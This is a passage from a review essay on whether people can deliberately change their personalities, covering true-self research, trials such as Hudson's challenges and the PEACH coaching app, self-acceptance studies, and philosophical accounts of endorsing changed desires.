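Research on the "true self" may explain why improvement seems so harmless. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman distinguish the self, which includes all of a person's characteristics, from the true self, the smaller set that people regard as who someone really is. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* know that Scrooge is still the same man after he turns from miserly to generous, but they tend to think that the generous Scrooge has discovered his true nature.

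In the studies Strohminger and colleagues review, people treat moral traits as the most important part of the true self. Some of the evidence comes from families of people with dementia. Relatives were more likely to feel that the patient had changed deep down if the patient had frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities, than if the patient had Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory.

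People also think that the true self is good. When participants read about a man who changed, they attributed the change to his surface self if he became a neglectful father and to his true self if he became a loving one. People differ in what they count as good. When participants considered a man who was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong, liberals tended to attribute the attraction to his true self, and conservatives did not.

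People consider other people's true selves good as well as their own, although they usually judge themselves more generously in other respects. Even misanthropes hold this belief, and researchers have also found it in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Buddhist Tibetans, whose tradition denies that there is a self, still considered moral traits the most central to what a person is. Strohminger and colleagues allow that some people, such as those with depression, may not see their own true selves as good.

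The belief in a good true self would explain why the enabling taglines worked, since "enabling" suggests releasing something that was already there, while "enhancement" suggests adding something foreign. The same belief may also connect the two explanations for why so few students wanted a kindness pill. Someone who believes she is kind deep down can see kindness as essential to who she is and, for the same reason, think she doesn't need a pill.

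Asking people which of their desires are really theirs may be a poor way to learn what they want, because their answers may mostly show which desires they approve of. If a friend answers for them, the answers may show what the friend approves of.

### Three versions of Sandra

Many people feel that the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict is not really his, and philosophers usually explain this by saying that he rejects it. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that this explanation is wrong. He describes three versions of a woman called Sandra.

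| Sandra's situation | What she feels | What she wishes | What most people place in her true self, according to Knobe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addict | a craving for heroin | to stop craving it | the wish to stop |
| Friend of heroin users | an aversion to heroin | to lose the aversion and fit in | the aversion |
| Student | a strong desire to study subject A | to stop wanting A and concentrate on B | the desire for A |

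The first case cannot show why people exclude the craving from Sandra's true self. The reason could be that she rejects the craving or that most people consider what she craves bad.

In the second case, Sandra rejects her aversion to heroin. If rejection were what mattered, people should exclude the aversion from her true self. They tend to include it, presumably because they think avoiding heroin is good. But she wants to lose the aversion to fit in with her friends, so people may discount her wish as the result of peer pressure. A fairer version would have Sandra reach the same wish alone, after long thought.

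In the third case, neither subject is better than the other, so any remaining difference should come from the conflict between Sandra's urge and her considered judgement. She stays up at night reading about A, then decides each time that this is a mistake and that she should concentrate on B. According to Knobe, most people think the desire for A belongs more to her true self, which is the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts.

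This case is not entirely neutral either. Sandra's nights with her books make A sound like something she loves, while B is only what she thinks she ought to do. In Higgins's terms, her wish may come from her ought self rather than her ideal self. Researchers could test a version in which she loves B, is bored by A, and keeps drifting back to A out of habit. If people still placed A in her true self, Knobe's argument would be stronger.

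Knobe suggests that philosophers may have mistaken a correlation for a cause. The urges people reject in themselves are often bad, such as urges to use drugs or commit violence. Onlookers exclude these urges from the true self because they are bad, but it is easy to assume they do so because the person rejected them.

A defender of second-order desires can accept all of this and reply that Knobe's cases concern which desires people regard as part of Sandra's true self, not which desire should have authority over what she does. Someone might think that the real Sandra loves subject A and still think that she should follow her considered judgement and study B. Strohminger and colleagues also treat the true self as something ordinary people believe in, which leaves open whether anyone has one.

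Liberals and conservatives disagree about which of the same man's desires belong to his true self because they have different moral views. This supports the reply, since if such judgements decided which of his desires had authority, the answer would depend on who was judging.

The reply does weaken one argument for second-order desires. An addict's craving may seem foreign to him only because heroin is bad for him, so a philosopher can no longer infer from this case that the addict's rejection of the craving makes it foreign. To show that the addict's second-order desire has authority, the philosopher needs an argument that works equally well for the version of Sandra who wishes she could enjoy heroin.

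## What happens when people try to change their personalities

People who want more of a trait tend to gain a little of it over a few months, at least when researchers question them every week. Those who carry out specific tasks seem to gain more. But most of the evidence comes from people rating themselves, and studies that did not contact participants for six months or a year found no such gain.

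### Vague goals and specific plans

*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) describes two early experiments. Students rated their traits and how much they wanted to change them, then rated their traits again every week for 16 weeks. The first experiment had 135 students and the second had 151 (Jarrett, 2015, *You can change your personality at will*). In both, students who wanted more of a trait tended to report larger gains in it than other students did.

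In each experiment, Hudson and Fraley also gave extra help to half of the students, chosen at random. In the first experiment, these students described what achieving the change would look like, then listed three ways to work towards it over the next week. Every week they rated their success from 0 to 100% and set goals again. Jarrett reports that students who did this exercise changed less in the direction they wanted than students who didn't.

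The goals were probably too vague. Good Medicine's *New research describes effective ways of changing long-term personality traits* (2015) quotes several of them, including "learn to love myself more" and "stay organized". A student who resolves to stay organised hasn't decided what to do or when, and she can't easily tell at the end of the week whether she has done it.

In the second experiment, Hudson and Fraley warned students that broad goals were nearly impossible to attain and coached them to write down small steps, such as phoning Andrew to invite him to lunch on Tuesday. Students also made if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, such as "If I feel stressed, I will phone my mother." These plans link an action to a situation, so students don't have to work out what to do in the moment. This time, students who received help increased more in extraversion, conscientiousness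 and emotional stability than those who did not.

Hudson and Fraley had made other changes too, checking more often that students still had the same goals and asking about specific everyday behaviours. Good Medicine suggests that keeping track of behaviour may have helped, much as wearing a pedometer gets people to walk more. But the students without coaching also reported their behaviour, so record-keeping alone can't explain why the coached students gained more. It may have made the plans more effective, which would partly explain why help worked in one experiment and not in the other. Neither experiment directly compared vague goals with specific ones.

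### Wanting to change without a programme

Most people who want to change have no coach. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) pools 12 studies of 2,238 people to estimate how well wanting to change a trait predicts actual change. Over 16 weeks, people with a strong desire to become more extraverted or emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations more in that trait than people with an average desire. For agreeableness and openness, the difference was about 0.05.

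These differences are small. A gain of 0.16 moves an average person ahead of about six more people in 100, and a gain of 0.05 moves them ahead of about two. The estimates are unlikely to omit disappointing results, because the researchers included all the relevant data their laboratories had collected by May 2019. But the laboratories used similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect all 12 studies.

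Erica Baranski and colleagues used a different method and found no gain. *Want to Change Your Personality?* (Blue, 2020) reports that they asked about 360 students and 500 other adults, aged 19 to 82, whether they wanted to change anything about their personalities. Those who did described the change in their own words. The researchers deliberately did not intervene, and measured the students' traits again after six months and the other adults' after a year.

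Neither group's wishes predicted change in the desired direction. The students who most wanted to become more conscientious became less so. Those who wanted to become more extraverted became more agreeable and emotionally stable instead. Baranski suggests that these students had worked on being friendlier and less nervous in company. In 2015, Robinson and colleagues also found that wishes did not predict change over a year.

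Baranski thinks contact with researchers explains the difference. A weekly questionnaire about talkativeness reminds a quiet student that she meant to speak up more. But the studies also differed in length, and people may change a little in four months and slip back by the end of the year. They also measured the wishes differently, and an effect as small as 0.05 would be easy to miss in a few hundred people. None of this explains why the students who wanted to be more conscientious became less so, although Baranski points out that they had started with low conscientiousness, which may have made it harder to follow through.

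Researchers could test the effect of contact by randomly assigning people who want similar changes to weekly questionnaires or none, then measuring everyone again after a year.

### Accepting a challenge and completing it

Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, examined what people have to do, beyond wishing, to change their personalities. They studied 377 students on personality psychology courses for 15 weeks. Students chose an average of two traits to work on, and a website offered them small tasks called challenges. The researchers wrote 50 challenges for each trait, based on suggestions from 11 experts.

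An easy challenge for conscientiousness was to organise the icons on one's phone, and a hard one was to volunteer to take responsibility for something, such as a group project. The challenges for emotional stability were less direct because telling people to stop feeling angry seemed unlikely to work. The researchers instead suggested activities that earlier research had linked to fewer negative emotions, such as exercise, meditation and keeping a journal.

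Students accepted between one and four challenges a week and later reported how often they had completed each one. They completed 79% of them at least once. The researchers could therefore separate the effects of choosing a trait, accepting challenges and completing them. With some terms left out, their statistical model was:

trait score = a + b₁ × month + b₂ × month × challenges completed + b₃ × month × challenges accepted + b₄ × month × trait chosen

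A positive b₂ means that students who completed more challenges gained more of the trait each month than students who had accepted just as many but completed fewer. For extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability, b₂ was 0.04, so students who completed one standard deviation more challenges gained an extra 0.04 standard deviations a month. The result for agreeableness was similar but less certain, and the result for openness was slightly negative.

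The model predicts that a student who completed no extraversion challenges would become slightly less extraverted during the semester, while one who completed two a week would gain 0.17 standard deviations. Students who had chosen extraversion typically completed about one a week. Harder challenges did not generally produce larger gains than easy ones, so saying hello to a stranger may be as useful as organising an event.

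Choosing a trait didn't predict improvement once the model included completed challenges. In that model, accepting more challenges went with smaller gains, or losses, for every trait except openness. Hudson and colleagues conclude that accepting challenges without completing them may backfire. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that accepting challenges doesn't help. Students who accepted many challenges generally completed many (the correlations ran from .83 to .94), so the estimate of harm depends on the few who did not. When the researchers left completion out of the model, accepting more challenges made almost no difference on average.

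The study also can't show that completing challenges caused the gains. Every student was offered challenges and chose how many to do. The model used totals for the whole semester, so the gains could instead have led students to complete more challenges. A student who had become more outgoing by October, for example, might find it easier to introduce herself to strangers in November. Drop-out is another problem, since only 115 students provided data for the fifteenth time, and more conscientious students took part more often.

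### A coach on the phone

A much larger trial tested the smartphone app PEACH, short for "personality coach". Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018) published the plan in advance in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*. They looked for German-speaking adults who wanted to change, and excluded anyone who was in therapy or whose answers suggested a mental disorder.

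Participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire, saw their scores and picked one change. They could choose to increase or decrease any trait, except that the researchers would not help anyone become less emotionally stable. Participants also asked at least three friends, relatives or partners to rate them. For one week they behaved as usual and reported on their moods and behaviour four times a day. Ten weeks of coaching followed.

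The coach was a chatbot that mostly followed prewritten scripts. In the morning it sent a short film or scientific information about personality. On Sundays it suggested three tasks, such as tidying part of the flat every day. The participant picked one and wrote an if-then plan for the coming week. In the evening the chatbot asked whether she'd had a chance to carry out the plan and whether she had done so.

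Each week also had a theme. In the first week, participants told up to three friends or relatives about the change they wanted and agreed to keep them informed. In later weeks they looked for people and places that made the new behaviour easier or harder, listed the advantages and disadvantages of changing, and copied someone who already behaved as they wished to. The app showed them their progress and gave them credits for taking part, which they could exchange for tickets in a cash lottery.

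Most participants chose to work on emotional stability, conscientiousness or extraversion. Among those who finished, the emotional stability group was 79% women, while the extraversion group was 63% men and mostly single.

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants who received coaching changed more than those randomly assigned to wait a month before starting. By the end of the programme, people who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and people who wanted less rated themselves 0.58 lower. Their friends and relatives saw an increase of 0.35 in people who wanted more of a trait and a decrease of 0.22 in people who wanted less, though the decrease was small enough to be due to chance. The changes were still there three months later.

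*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* divides the self-ratings into narrower facets. The table shows the change since the start, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Aim | Facet | End of coaching | Three months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More extraversion | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | 0.12* | 0.15* |
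| | Energy level | 0.20* | 0.17* |
| More conscientiousness | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| | Organisation | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09* | 0.19* |
| More emotional stability | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |

People who tried to become more extraverted reported mainly becoming more sociable. Those who tried to become more conscientious got more done and were tidier, but did not become more responsible. The facets that changed are also the ones people most often want to change, so participants may have put more effort into them. Depression fell only in some respects, as participants felt more comfortable with themselves and more optimistic after setbacks but did not feel sad less often.

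Friends and relatives reported a significant change on only one facet, assertiveness, which had risen by 0.40 three months after the coaching ended. Participants themselves had reported no significant change in it. Splitting the observers' ratings into small groups made real changes harder to detect. For extraversion, for example, observers rated only 76 participants at the end of the coaching.

Drop-out makes the results harder to trust. Of the 1,523 people who filled in the first questionnaire, 552 completed the one at the end of the coaching. They had been slightly more conscientious at the start than those who left, especially according to their friends and relatives. People who were making no progress may also have been more likely to stop. If those who finished gained 0.5 standard deviations and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain among all those who began would be only 0.18.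 That assumption is pessimistic, but nobody knows how much the people who left had changed. A later follow-up suggested that the gains lasted for a year or even grew, but many participants had dropped out by then too.

The comparison with the waiting group covers only the first month, so the trial can't show how much people would have changed over three months without a coach. People who score unusually low on a questionnaire often score closer to average the next time, even if nothing about them has changed. This probably doesn't explain the gains, because people on the waiting list should then have moved towards their goals too, and they did not.

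### Traits people did not choose to change

Hudson has also tested whether people need to choose the change. SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* describes two four-month studies. In one, Hudson randomly assigned 175 students to work on either conscientiousness or emotional stability. In the other, more than 400 students chose a trait, but half of them secretly received challenges for a different one.

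Students who completed more conscientiousness challenges became more conscientious, even if they had not chosen to work on that trait and did not know what the tasks were for. The emotional stability challenges helped only students who had chosen to work on emotional stability. For other students, these challenges had no effect or made their emotional stability worse.

Hudson suspects that people can become more conscientious by doing things like cleaning a room or using a calendar, even if they don't want to change, but that keeping a journal or thinking positively calms people only if they want to be calmer. The questionnaires may contribute to this difference, since their questions about conscientiousness are mostly about behaviour, while those about emotional stability are mostly about feelings. A student who has cleaned her desk every week can truthfully say that she keeps things tidy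 even if she doesn't care about tidiness, but keeping a journal every week gives her no reason to say she worries less unless it has helped.

In a review of 207 clinical studies, neuroticism changed the most of any trait, and it fell, although the treatments were generally aimed at mental health problems rather than personality. This seems to contradict the result for emotional stability, but patients who seek treatment for anxiety or depression presumably want to feel better. They may have the motivation that Hudson's students lacked, even if they have never thought of neuroticism as something to change.

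Hudson sees the result for conscientiousness as promising for schools and companies, which could help people become more organised by asking for fairly small changes. But an employer could do the same to someone who was happy being disorganised, so a rise in conscientiousness after training doesn't show that the person wanted to change.

### What the reviews conclude

*A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) pooled seven studies of programmes designed to help people change. The table shows the average change from before a programme to after it, in standard deviations, with the 95% confidence interval.

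| Trait | Average change | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Emotional stability | 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Openness | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.52 |
| All traits | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |

Programmes seem to work overall, but the interval for all traits together only just excludes zero. For three of the five traits, the data are compatible with no change. The interval for emotional stability is wide partly because there were only four results. There was no sign that failed studies had gone unpublished, but a test based on seven studies could easily miss them.

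Because these figures measure change from before to after, they include change that would have happened anyway. Haehner and colleagues estimate that people change by about 0.04 standard deviations in three months of ordinary life. People with a strong desire to change gain about 0.14 without any programme. If that is right, a programme adds only about 0.08 for someone who already wants to change. This figure is rough because it comes from comparing different groups in different studies. In the studies with a later follow-up, the average gain was 0.31 at the end of the programme and 0.37 at the follow-up, so the gains did not seem to fade.

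It is unclear which parts of the programmes matter. All of the programmes taught participants about personality, nearly all had them set goals, and most added several other techniques. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions* also describes the effects as small and varied, and suggests that programmes make too little use of research on how personality changes from moment to moment.

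In *Volitional Personality Development*, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) review the theory and evidence and recommend next steps for research. They want trials that compare a programme with another activity instead of a waiting list, longer follow-ups, and measures other than self-ratings. They also suggest that programmes aim for skills and flexibility. For example, a quiet engineer might learn to speak up in meetings without becoming more outgoing elsewhere. Their ethical concerns include harm to participants and pressure to conform. Programmes could also widen social inequalities, perhaps because people with more time and money would find it easier to take part.

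### Whether people report the change they expect

Someone who has spent ten weeks trying to become tidier has reasons to say she is tidier. She may want to please the researchers or feel that her effort paid off. She may also believe it because she remembers her tidy days better than her messy ones.

The compassion study by Kemmerly and Jayawickreme is especially open to this objection. For five weeks, the 87 people who had chosen compassion and the 92 who had chosen conscientiousness made if-then plans and reviewed their progress every three days. Both groups reported gains in the trait they had chosen. But the study had no untreated group, and Kemmerly and Jayawickreme acknowledge that participants may have reported what they expected or what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The pooled result for agreeableness is also uncertain, so there is little good evidence that people can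 deliberately make themselves kinder.

A waiting list does not fully account for people's expectations of improvement. Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) used one for this purpose in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, when they compared self-improvement with self-acceptance. A waiting list can show whether people report improvement merely because they answer the same questions again. But people on the list know they haven't started, so they have less reason to expect improvement than people who have.

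A change in only the intended trait is also weak evidence that personality has really changed. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* describes a small trial completed by 24 people with multiple sclerosis and 20 healthy adults. Those who received coaching rated themselves 0.93 standard deviations more conscientious, while the waiting group did not change. The coaching had no effect on neuroticism, depression or anxiety, which makes it less likely that participants had simply become more positive about everything. But they had signed up with a "Conscientiousness Coach", so they would have expected their conscientiousness to improve more than their mood.

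Other results are harder to explain by expectations. In Hudson and Fraley's first experiment, students who set themselves weekly goals reported less of the change they wanted than students who set none. Students who completed openness challenges did not report becoming more open. In Hudson's later research, students became more conscientious without being told that this was the purpose of their tasks, although some may have guessed it from challenges such as cleaning their desks.

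Wishful thinking is also less likely to distort answers to specific questions about behaviour. Jarrett points out that it is easier to remember whether you hugged someone today than how talkative you have been. In Hudson and Fraley's research, students' reports of such behaviours also changed in the direction the students wanted.

The observers' ratings in the PEACH trial are better evidence than the participants' own, but observers could have overestimated or underestimated the change. The coach told participants to discuss their plans with friends or relatives, and participants also chose friends or relatives as their observers, so some observers probably knew what change to look for. But people who have known someone for years may be slow to notice a change, and a parent may never see how a person behaves at work.

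*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) studied 165 adults aged 19 to 78 in an eight-week course on handling emotions and getting on with other people. Participants filled in questionnaires and took an implicit association test, which is harder to fake and is meant to measure how readily people connect words about themselves with words for a trait. Questionnaire scores improved for both emotional stability and extraversion, and older participants gained about as much as younger ones. Implicit test scores changed only for extraversion. This analysis did not compare participants with the group still waiting to take the course, so practice at the test might explain some of the change.

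Expectations probably explain some, but not all, of the self-reported gains. For people who wanted more of a trait, the observers' figure of 0.35 is a more cautious estimate of what PEACH achieved than the participants' 0.52, and the true average may be lower still if those who dropped out gained less. A better test would compare programmes that sounded equally promising, with participants rated by people who did not know which one they had received. It would also help to have records of behaviour, such as the phone locations and call logs that Stieger and colleagues planned to collect, which could show whether someone who says she has become more sociable actually goes out more.

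## Whether the wish survives: changing, accepting oneself and looking back

A woman who wishes she were more sociable can lose the wish by becoming more sociable or by deciding that she is sociable enough as she is. Either one closes the gap between her actual and ideal selves, so a researcher who measures only the gap can't tell which happened.

Suppose Marta rates her sociability at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and her ideal at 4. A year later the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1, which could have come about like this:

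| What happened | Actual | Ideal | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| She became more sociable | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| She lowered her ideal | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| She did some of each | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

Lowering an ideal can be sensible or sad. Marta may have noticed that she likes quiet evenings, or she may have given up after a string of awkward parties. Philosophers call desires "adaptive preferences" when people form them because they cannot satisfy their old ones.

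### Self-improvement against self-acceptance

Krämer and colleagues tested both ways of closing the gap between people's actual and ideal personalities. Their three studies had 2,094 participants aged 18 to 75, about half of them women. In the first two studies, they randomly assigned people to a three-month online programme that taught either self-improvement, the usual approach, or self-acceptance. Participants rated their actual and ideal personalities and their well-being.

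In Study 1, which had about 700 participants, people in both the self-improvement and self-acceptance programmes reported changing. Neither group lowered its ideals, although one might expect self-acceptance to have that effect. Average neuroticism fell from 3.29 to 3.08 with self-improvement and from 3.31 to 3.13 with self-acceptance, while the average ideal stayed within 0.05 points of where it began. Life satisfaction rose by about a quarter of a point in both groups.

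Study 2 added a waiting list and another questionnaire six months after the start. The table gives the averages at the start and after three months, from Krämer and colleagues' supplementary tables.

| Average rating | Self-improvement | Self-acceptance | Waiting list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism, actual | 3.25 → 3.06 | 3.22 → 3.07 | 3.33 → 3.20 |
| Neuroticism, ideal | 1.67 → 1.71 | 1.70 → 1.70 | 1.67 → 1.70 |
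| Conscientiousness, actual | 3.40 → 3.53 | 3.37 → 3.47 | 3.39 → 3.50 |
| Conscientiousness, ideal | 4.42 → 4.42 | 4.41 → 4.45 | 4.42 → 4.39 |
| Extraversion, actual | 2.78 → 2.90 | 2.84 → 2.95 | 2.80 → 2.89 |
| Extraversion, ideal | 3.91 → 3.90 | 3.92 → 3.90 | 3.92 → 3.89 |
| Life satisfaction | 2.68 → 2.96 | 2.78 → 3.03 | 2.69 → 2.90 |
| Self-esteem | 3.20 → 3.53 | 3.19 → 3.47 | 3.22 → 3.43 |

People on the waiting list also became calmer, more organised, more outgoing and happier, and their changes did not differ to a statistically significant degree from those of people in the programmes. The waiting list had only 174 people, about half as many as each programme, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Self-esteem, for example, rose by 0.33 points with self-improvement and 0.21 on the waiting list. Even so, much of the change shown in the first two columns also happened without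 a programme.

Study 3 compared three kinds of control group to explore why people might improve while they wait. In one, life satisfaction (2.94 to 2.95) and neuroticism barely changed. In the other two, life satisfaction rose by 0.19 and 0.25 points. That first group had started out the most satisfied and least neurotic, so it had less room to recover. Krämer and colleagues conclude that their advertising for the programmes may have attracted people who were likely to improve anyway, and may have led participants to expect improvement or to report what the researchers hoped for.

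This weakens the case for the programmes more than the case for wanting to change. People's ideals for their own personalities hardly changed on average in any group, even among those who had spent three months learning to accept themselves. Practising self-acceptance more often was not associated with a larger drop in ideals in either study. In Study 1, people who practised more reported larger changes in four of the five traits, but this mostly did not replicate in Study 2.

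People's ideals also stopped short of the ends of the scale. In Study 1 the average ideal was about 3.9 for extraversion and 4.5 for productiveness, so people seem to have wanted a particular level rather than as much as possible. Their average ideal for compassion was about 3.9, only 0.3 points above how they rated themselves, compared with a gap of 1.4 points for productiveness. This difference fits the low priority people give to moral change.

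### How long individual wishes last

The average ideal can stay the same even when individuals change theirs. If Marta lowers her ideal sociability from 4 to 3 while her neighbour raises his from 3 to 4, the average doesn't change. To detect such changes, researchers would have to compare each person's earlier and later answers, and many have had no reason to, because they were using the wish to predict the trait. Hudson and colleagues, for example, asked students which traits they wanted to work on only at the start of their 15-week study. A student who chose to become extraverted but lost interest in the fourth week still counted as having chosen it.

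Some apparent changes of mind will also be measurement error. In the studies by Krämer and colleagues, the internal consistency of ideal ratings ranged from .70 to .81, compared with .78 to .91 for actual ratings. A person's ideal score could therefore change slightly even if her ideal stayed the same.

The results for one facet, sociability, suggest that people do sometimes lower their ideals. The average ideal for sociability fell slightly in all six groups that rated their ideals more than once. On the waiting list, it dropped from 3.74 to 3.58 over three months, while actual sociability went from 2.54 to 2.56. The gap between them narrowed almost entirely because the ideal fell. But 27 of the 174 people on the list did not return for the second questionnaire, and those who stayed may have had lower ideals from the beginning. With 15 facets, one is also likely to show an odd pattern by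 chance.

People may be poor at predicting how long a wish will last. 80,000 Hours' *We change more than we expect* describes research on what psychologists call the end of history illusion. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 described their current personality, values and preferences. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half predicted how they would answer in ten years. The second group expected less change than the first remembered.

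That result could mean that people underestimate future change or that they exaggerate past change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* gives some support to the first reading, at least for traits. In a representative sample of 887 Americans, people rated the Big Five as changing less over a lifetime than nearly every other attribute on a list. But in data on 166,971 people in four countries, average traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. These data don't show that wishes about traits are equally changeable. There seems to be little direct evidence on how many people who want to be more outgoing still want it six months later.

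### Whether people know how they have changed

People need to know how they have changed before they can judge whether the change was worth having. In *Do people know how they've changed?* (2019), Hudson, Derringer and Briley measured participants' traits over 16 weeks and asked them how they thought they had changed. The average correlation between measured and perceived change was .49.

That is a moderate correlation. If both measures follow bell curves, about one in three people who changed more than average would think they had changed less than average. *Do people know how their personality has changed?* also reports some agreement between perceived and measured change, over a longer period. Its 290 students filled in a Big Five questionnaire when they entered college and again four years later, then said how much they had changed on each trait. They tended to think they had changed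 substantially.

Some of the mistakes may be in the self-ratings rather than in people's memories. "Measured" change is the difference between two self-ratings, and either can be wrong. A student who moves in with very tidy flatmates and starts cleaning every week may rate herself as less tidy than she did before, because she now compares herself with them, and yet correctly remember that she used to be less tidy.

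People may also disagree about what counts as change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* suggests that some see self-help as uncovering someone they could always have been. A man who has stopped losing his temper might then say that his personality is the same and that the shouting was never really him. This would fit the common belief that a person's true self is good, but his account would look inaccurate even if he remembered every quarrel.

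### Whether getting the change makes people happier

In *Changing for the Better?* (2016), Hudson and Fraley followed people for about four months and found that those whose traits changed in the way they wanted tended to report greater well-being. This suggests that many wishes to change are not mistakes, though it can't show that the new traits made people happier. A good new relationship, for example, could make someone more satisfied with her life and also make her feel less anxious and more outgoing.

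Programmes offer a better chance of separating cause from effect. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* cites a study in which life satisfaction rose after the smartphone coaching programme and was still higher three months later. But life satisfaction also rose among people on Krämer and colleagues' waiting list, so researchers need a comparison group over the full period before they can attribute such a rise to the new traits.

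The same paper describes experiments in which people acted more extraverted for short periods, such as a week. They generally felt better, but the more introverted participants also reported more negative feelings and tiredness. These may be the people who most want to be outgoing, since people tend to want what they lack. The tiredness might fade once the behaviour becomes a habit, but a one-week experiment is too short to show this. *Interindividual Differences in Treatment Effects of a Personality Change Intervention* also points out that little is known about how much the benefits differ from person to person. Some people could regret taking part even if satisfaction rises on average.

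### Three tests of a wish

Sutton's *Changing Ourselves* describes two traditional views of someone who changes her personality. The first is that the change is a sign of inauthenticity or mental disorder and goes with lower well-being. The second is that she is developing and becoming more authentic. One could decide which view fits a particular case by asking whether the wish to change persisted, whether fulfilling it satisfied her and whether she endorses the result.

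These tests can give different results. Ines, a teacher, wanted for ten years to be more ambitious, and eventually she was. She is now head of her school, works most weekends and sleeps badly. She is less happy than she was, but she wouldn't go back, because the school is much better and she is proud of it. For about one summer, her brother Luis wanted to be more easy-going. By autumn he had forgotten the wish, but he had relaxed, and he has enjoyed life more ever since. He also forgets birthdays and lets friends down, and when he thinks about it he believes he was a better man before.

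| Test | Ines | Luis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wish persisted | Yes | No |
| Fulfilling it satisfied the person | No | Yes |
| The changed person endorses it | Yes | No |

Luis and Ines would both disagree with the conclusion a researcher would reach by measuring only life satisfaction, which is that Luis had wanted the right thing and Ines had not.

Persistence is hard to measure once a wish has come true, because someone who has become tidy no longer wants to be tidier. Repeated ideal-self ratings are more useful here, since they can show whether her ideal level of tidiness has stayed the same. A wish can also persist for poor reasons, for instance because someone's father renews it by criticizing them at every visit.

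To learn whether people endorse a change in their personality, researchers need to ask whether they would undo it now that they know what it is like. Trials of personality change rarely seem to include this question. Ideal-self ratings come fairly close to answering it. If a man has become more sociable and his ideal is the same as before, he has at least not turned against the change. But people can only endorse changes they think have happened, and a correlation of .49 implies that some will endorse changes they did not make.

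### When the change produces the approval

Endorsement is appealing because Ines has lived both before and after the change, so she seems better placed to compare the two than she was at the start. But the change may have affected her judgement as well as her ambition. Ambitious people tend to think ambition is worth some lost sleep. In the extreme case, somebody could change a person and also make her approve of the change, whatever it was.

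People's approval of a change after it happens is evidence that the change was good only to the extent that they would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose a change is as likely to be bad as good, and that 95% of people approve afterwards if it was good and 30% if it was bad. A person's approval then raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 76%. If 90% of people would approve of a bad change, the chance rises only to 51%.

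*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, presents an extreme thought experiment in which a minor brain operation makes you want everything that actually happens. You would have no frustrated desires, but you would also stop trying to do anything, since there would be nothing you wanted to be different. The example challenges the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. By that standard the operation would be wonderful, but most of us would not want it.

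The paper considers two ways of judging a change in someone's desires. One is by the desires the person has beforehand. People tend to bring about what they want, so losing a desire usually looks bad by this standard. The paper argues that the standard would therefore make nearly every change a mistake, including those that come with growing up. This objection is less serious for the wishes psychologists study. Marta already wants to lose her craving for cigarettes, so losing it would be good by her present desires. The standard does fail for changes nobody wished for, such as a child's gradual loss of interest in becoming an astronaut.

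The alternative is to judge the change by the desires she has afterwards. If she could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking, the desire to take up woodworking seems better because she could satisfy it. But if desires that are easier to satisfy are better, then the best desires are those the world has already satisfied, and she should have the operation.

One might try to block this by requiring new desires to grow coherently out of old ones. Someone could then revise her desires step by step to remove conflicts, such as wanting something while wanting not to want it, but could not replace them all at once. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of those she had at five, yet she was right to change them. A person with no desires would also be perfectly coherent. A rule against having the operation also doesn't explain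 why life after it would be worse.

The paper's own answer is that desires can be fitting or unfitting, as other attitudes can. Fear fits things that could harm you, and desire fits things that are worth wanting. Satisfying a desire then adds to someone's well-being in proportion to how fitting it is:

well-being = (fit of desire 1 × how far it is satisfied) + (fit of desire 2 × how far it is satisfied) + …

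Suppose the operation leaves you with ten fully satisfied desires with a fit of 0.1 each, for a total of 1, whereas three fully satisfied desires with a fit of 0.9 each would total 2.7. You would be worse off after the operation, however much you approved of it, because you would have come to want things such as the injustice in the world.

This answer gives up the idea that a person's good depends only on what she wants. The paper accepts this consequence and tries to limit it by allowing that different things may be worth wanting for different individuals, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog. The larger problem is that it offers no method for finding out which desires are fitting. Anyone who knew which desires were fitting would have much less need to ask people whether they approve of how they have changed.

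### Paul on choosing and Callard on learning

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers the problem from the position of someone who has not yet changed. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also alter what they care about, such as having a first child or, in an imaginary case, becoming a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires say they love it and would never go back. You can't tell whether they have discovered something wonderful or whether vampires just like being vampires, and you can't imagine well enough what it would be like for you.

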